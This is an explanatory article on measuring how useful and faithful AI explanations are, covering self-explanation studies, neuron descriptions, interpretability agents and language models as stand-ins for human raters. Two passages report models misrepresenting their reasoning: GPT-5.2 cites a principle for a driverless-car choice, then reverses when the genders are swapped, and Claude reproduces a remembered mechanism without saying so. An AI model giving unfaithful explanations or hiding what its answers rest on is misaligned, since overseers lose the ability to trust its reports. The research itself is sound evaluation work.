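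In the study's main comparison of misleading explanations, which covered ten models, between 5.8 and 15.1% of each model's explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. One of these explanations was about a driverless car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

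A gain shows that an explanation contains usable information about how the model behaves on similar inputs, but not that the information came from the model's knowledge of itself. To test whether it did, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5).

| Models explained | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
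|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, too consistently for the difference to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers. But the other models' explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain, so the predictors were evidently helped mostly by reasoning that any capable model would give for the same answer. An explanation that mostly states the usual reasons can therefore have a high NSG, and we need to compare it with another model's explanation to see how much it adds.

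### Do people gain as much as models do?

All the predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar task to 28 people and two language-model judges. The researchers asked a model yes-or-no questions, then changed the questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or "all" with "some". The people and judges predicted the model's answers to the changed questions, with and without its explanations.

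| Predictor | Average gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 30 to 32 percentage points |
| Stronger judge | 15 to 16 points |
| People | 2 points (from 61.4% to 63.4%) |

A researcher who had tested only the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people. With about 700 human predictions in each condition, a two-point gain could easily be due to chance. People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. A persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess.

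The comparison is somewhat uneven. People saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the judges' averages cover explanations from three models. The judges also had to decide whether the available information allowed a prediction at all, whereas people always guessed. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, which suggests that it often declined to answer and that this counted as an error. If so, explanations could have raised the judges' accuracy by getting them to answer more often.

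Individual predictions did not match well either. The judge and the people gave the same answer about 60% of the time on questions with only two possible answers. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both the judge and the people, but the evidence for people is weak.

### Descriptions of a network's internal parts

Researchers use the same idea to check descriptions of neurons, the small units that make up a network. For each word or part of a word, a neuron in a language model has an activation, which is a number that shows how strongly it responds. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 texts marked with a neuron's activations and had it describe the neuron. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the description and new text, and had it predict the activations. The description's score is the correlation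 between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron has the following activations (the numbers are invented):

| | the | bus | reached | the | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from "road vehicles" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "transport" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The description "road vehicles" scores 0.90 and "transport" scores 0.99. "Road vehicles" scores high even though it doesn't account for the response to "harbour", because the correlation depends mainly on the strongest activation. Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most descriptions scored poorly.

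Predicting a number for every word takes a lot of computation when a sparse autoencoder has millions of features. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced scores based on easier tasks. In one, a language model is given a description of a feature and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In another, it predicts whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

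None of these scores shows whether a feature reflects anything the model learned, since features of random networks can score well too. The scores also depend on the choice of test texts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature, found in chat conversations and connected with refusing requests, that failed to generalise when the model read web pages. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a neuron in a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors. The explanations "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" would predict the neuron's activations equally well on such texts, but only the first would suggest that the model infers a person's gender from their job.

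The best example of a validated proxy for people may come from research on image networks. In earlier experiments, people saw some images that strongly activated a unit of a network and some that did not, and then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. People find this easy if the unit responds to something recognisable, such as stripes. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann et al., 2024) replaces the people with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The more often the program chooses correctly, the more interpretable the unit is considered to be.

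Their score correlated well with the existing human results. They then used it to pick new units that should be easy or hard, and tested those predictions on people. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in old data, because the predictions could have been wrong. After this test, they applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, too many for any human study to cover.

This validation was easier because the program did the same task as the people, people's performance was the standard, and the task depended mostly on visual similarity, which the program was built to estimate. The results apply to sets of example images shown to people in that task. They don't show that the score would work for written descriptions, or that understanding a unit helps an engineer find a fault in the network.

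### Agreement with published explanations

For larger mechanisms, some researchers have an AI agent study a network and then use a judge to compare its conclusions with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests this approach with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent runs experiments on attention heads, parts of a language model that move information between words, and describes what each head does. GPT-5 acts as the judge and matches each description to one of the published expert descriptions. By this measure the agent seemed competitive with human researchers, although its conclusions rarely matched theirs perfectly.

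The first problem was that Claude remembered one of the six published mechanisms. When the researchers asked about it, Claude listed individual heads and their functions without doing any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering that mechanism. For some of the others, Claude could guess a similar answer from the task alone. The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not say that it recognised the task while analysing the mechanism it remembered, and most of the explanations did not use the original paper's terms.

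Memory didn't fully explain the agent's agreement with the experts, however. When the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones, agreement fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Below that level, agreement barely changed, perhaps because the agent relied on memory or because it recovered the pattern despite the noise.

A simpler system, which described each head in one go from a fixed set of results, matched the experts' conclusions about as well as the agent did. The judge compared only conclusions, so it gave the agent no credit for designing new tests and revising its hypotheses.

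The published explanations were also doubtful in places. Experts had labelled one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. In a check of 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the label. Scoring agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility, even when the experts are interpretability researchers and the explanation is about a network's internals. The judge has the same weakness as an IoU computed from a radiologist's outline.

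The paper proposes a test that uses only the network. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers measure this change for every pair of heads, then check whether swapping heads within an explanation's groups changes the output less than swapping them with heads outside. Scores run from −1 to 1. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21. On four of five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts.

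This avoids relying on memory or expert opinion, but it tests only the grouping. An explanation that correctly grouped the heads that copy names but described them as counting vowels would get the same score as one that described them correctly.

### Language models as raters and participants

Some researchers ask a language model for its opinion of explanations instead of giving the model a task. In *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model takes the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rates explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with people's ratings. Most word-overlap scores in earlier studies had a lower correlation with people's ratings, but those studies used different explanations.

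The faithfulness rating needs particular caution because the judge can't run the model with different inputs. It sees only the explanation, the name of the method that produced it and some facts about the case, so it can rate only how faithful the explanation seems, perhaps relying partly on the method's reputation. People who rate the same explanation have the same difficulty, so their agreement doesn't solve it. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not treat the ratings as a direct substitute for human assessments.

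*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), is the broadest comparison of language models with human participants. They adapted five published studies and gave them to 14 language models to test whether the models would rank explanations in the same order as people had, even if the models' accuracy or ratings differed from people's. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human result.

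| Human study | What it compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Six ways of presenting a recommendation | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Counterfactual, causal or no explanations | 0.71 |
| Relying on AI advice | Advice with highlights, advice with similar cases, or no advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | Three dashboards for healthcare professionals | 0.57 |
| Advice after a loan refusal | Size of the suggested change and willingness to make it | 0.51 |

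The average over all five is 0.65. Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right while getting the numbers wrong. Let μ be people's average result with an explanation, and ε the difference between the model's result and theirs. The order of explanations i and j is sure to survive if

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ(i) − μ(j)|

Suppose bank clerks correctly predict 75% of decisions with one explanation and 60% with another, while a model correctly predicts 95% and 88%. The model's score is 20 points too high for the first explanation and 28 points too high for the second. These errors differ by 8 points, which is less than the clerks' gap of 15, so the first explanation still scores higher with the model. If the clerks' gap had been only 3 points, an 8-point difference in errors could have reversed the order.

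Small gaps between conditions are common in real studies. In the teaching study, people's accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with none. Kenny and colleagues treat this order as fixed, so their confidence intervals don't account for the possibility that repeating the study with new people could change the order.

The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. In three of the five studies, the models ranked only three conditions, which can be put in six orders. Three of those orders give a correlation of 0.5 or 1, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would have an even chance of a positive result. In each of these studies, between 12 and 14 of the 14 models had positive results. That is clearly better than chance, but models trained on similar data don't provide 14 independent tests. The loan study tested only whether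 models, like people, are less willing to follow advice that requires bigger changes. It didn't compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

In a text version of the study on AI advice, models did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their results. Kenny and colleagues report that version separately and don't include it in the 0.65. This problem will probably grow as models improve, because a model that can do a task alone can't show whether an explanation would help a person who can't. Newer models were not always better stand-ins in other respects. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus ranked the three dashboards mostly in the wrong order, with correlations of −0.5.

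A model may also have seen a study's material in training. The original teaching study used a well-known formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers replaced it with invented data and meaningless feature names. For the study on AI advice, they argue that remembered answers would raise a model's accuracy equally in every condition and leave the comparison intact. That is reasonable as long as the model's accuracy can still improve. But the argument doesn't cover a model that has read the study itself and remembers which explanation worked best, as happened with the published mechanism that Claude recognised. It is safest to test a stand-in on a human study whose results are still unpublished.

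Like Valerie Chen and colleagues, Kenny and colleagues want simulations to complement human studies, and they suggest testing a shortlist of explanations on people. About 100 simulated trials were usually enough to reproduce the ranking a model gave with all its data, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human one. A bank with ten explanation methods could use a language model to choose three for its clerks to try. The bank could also include one method the model ranked low, to check whether the shortlist had left out something the clerks could use.
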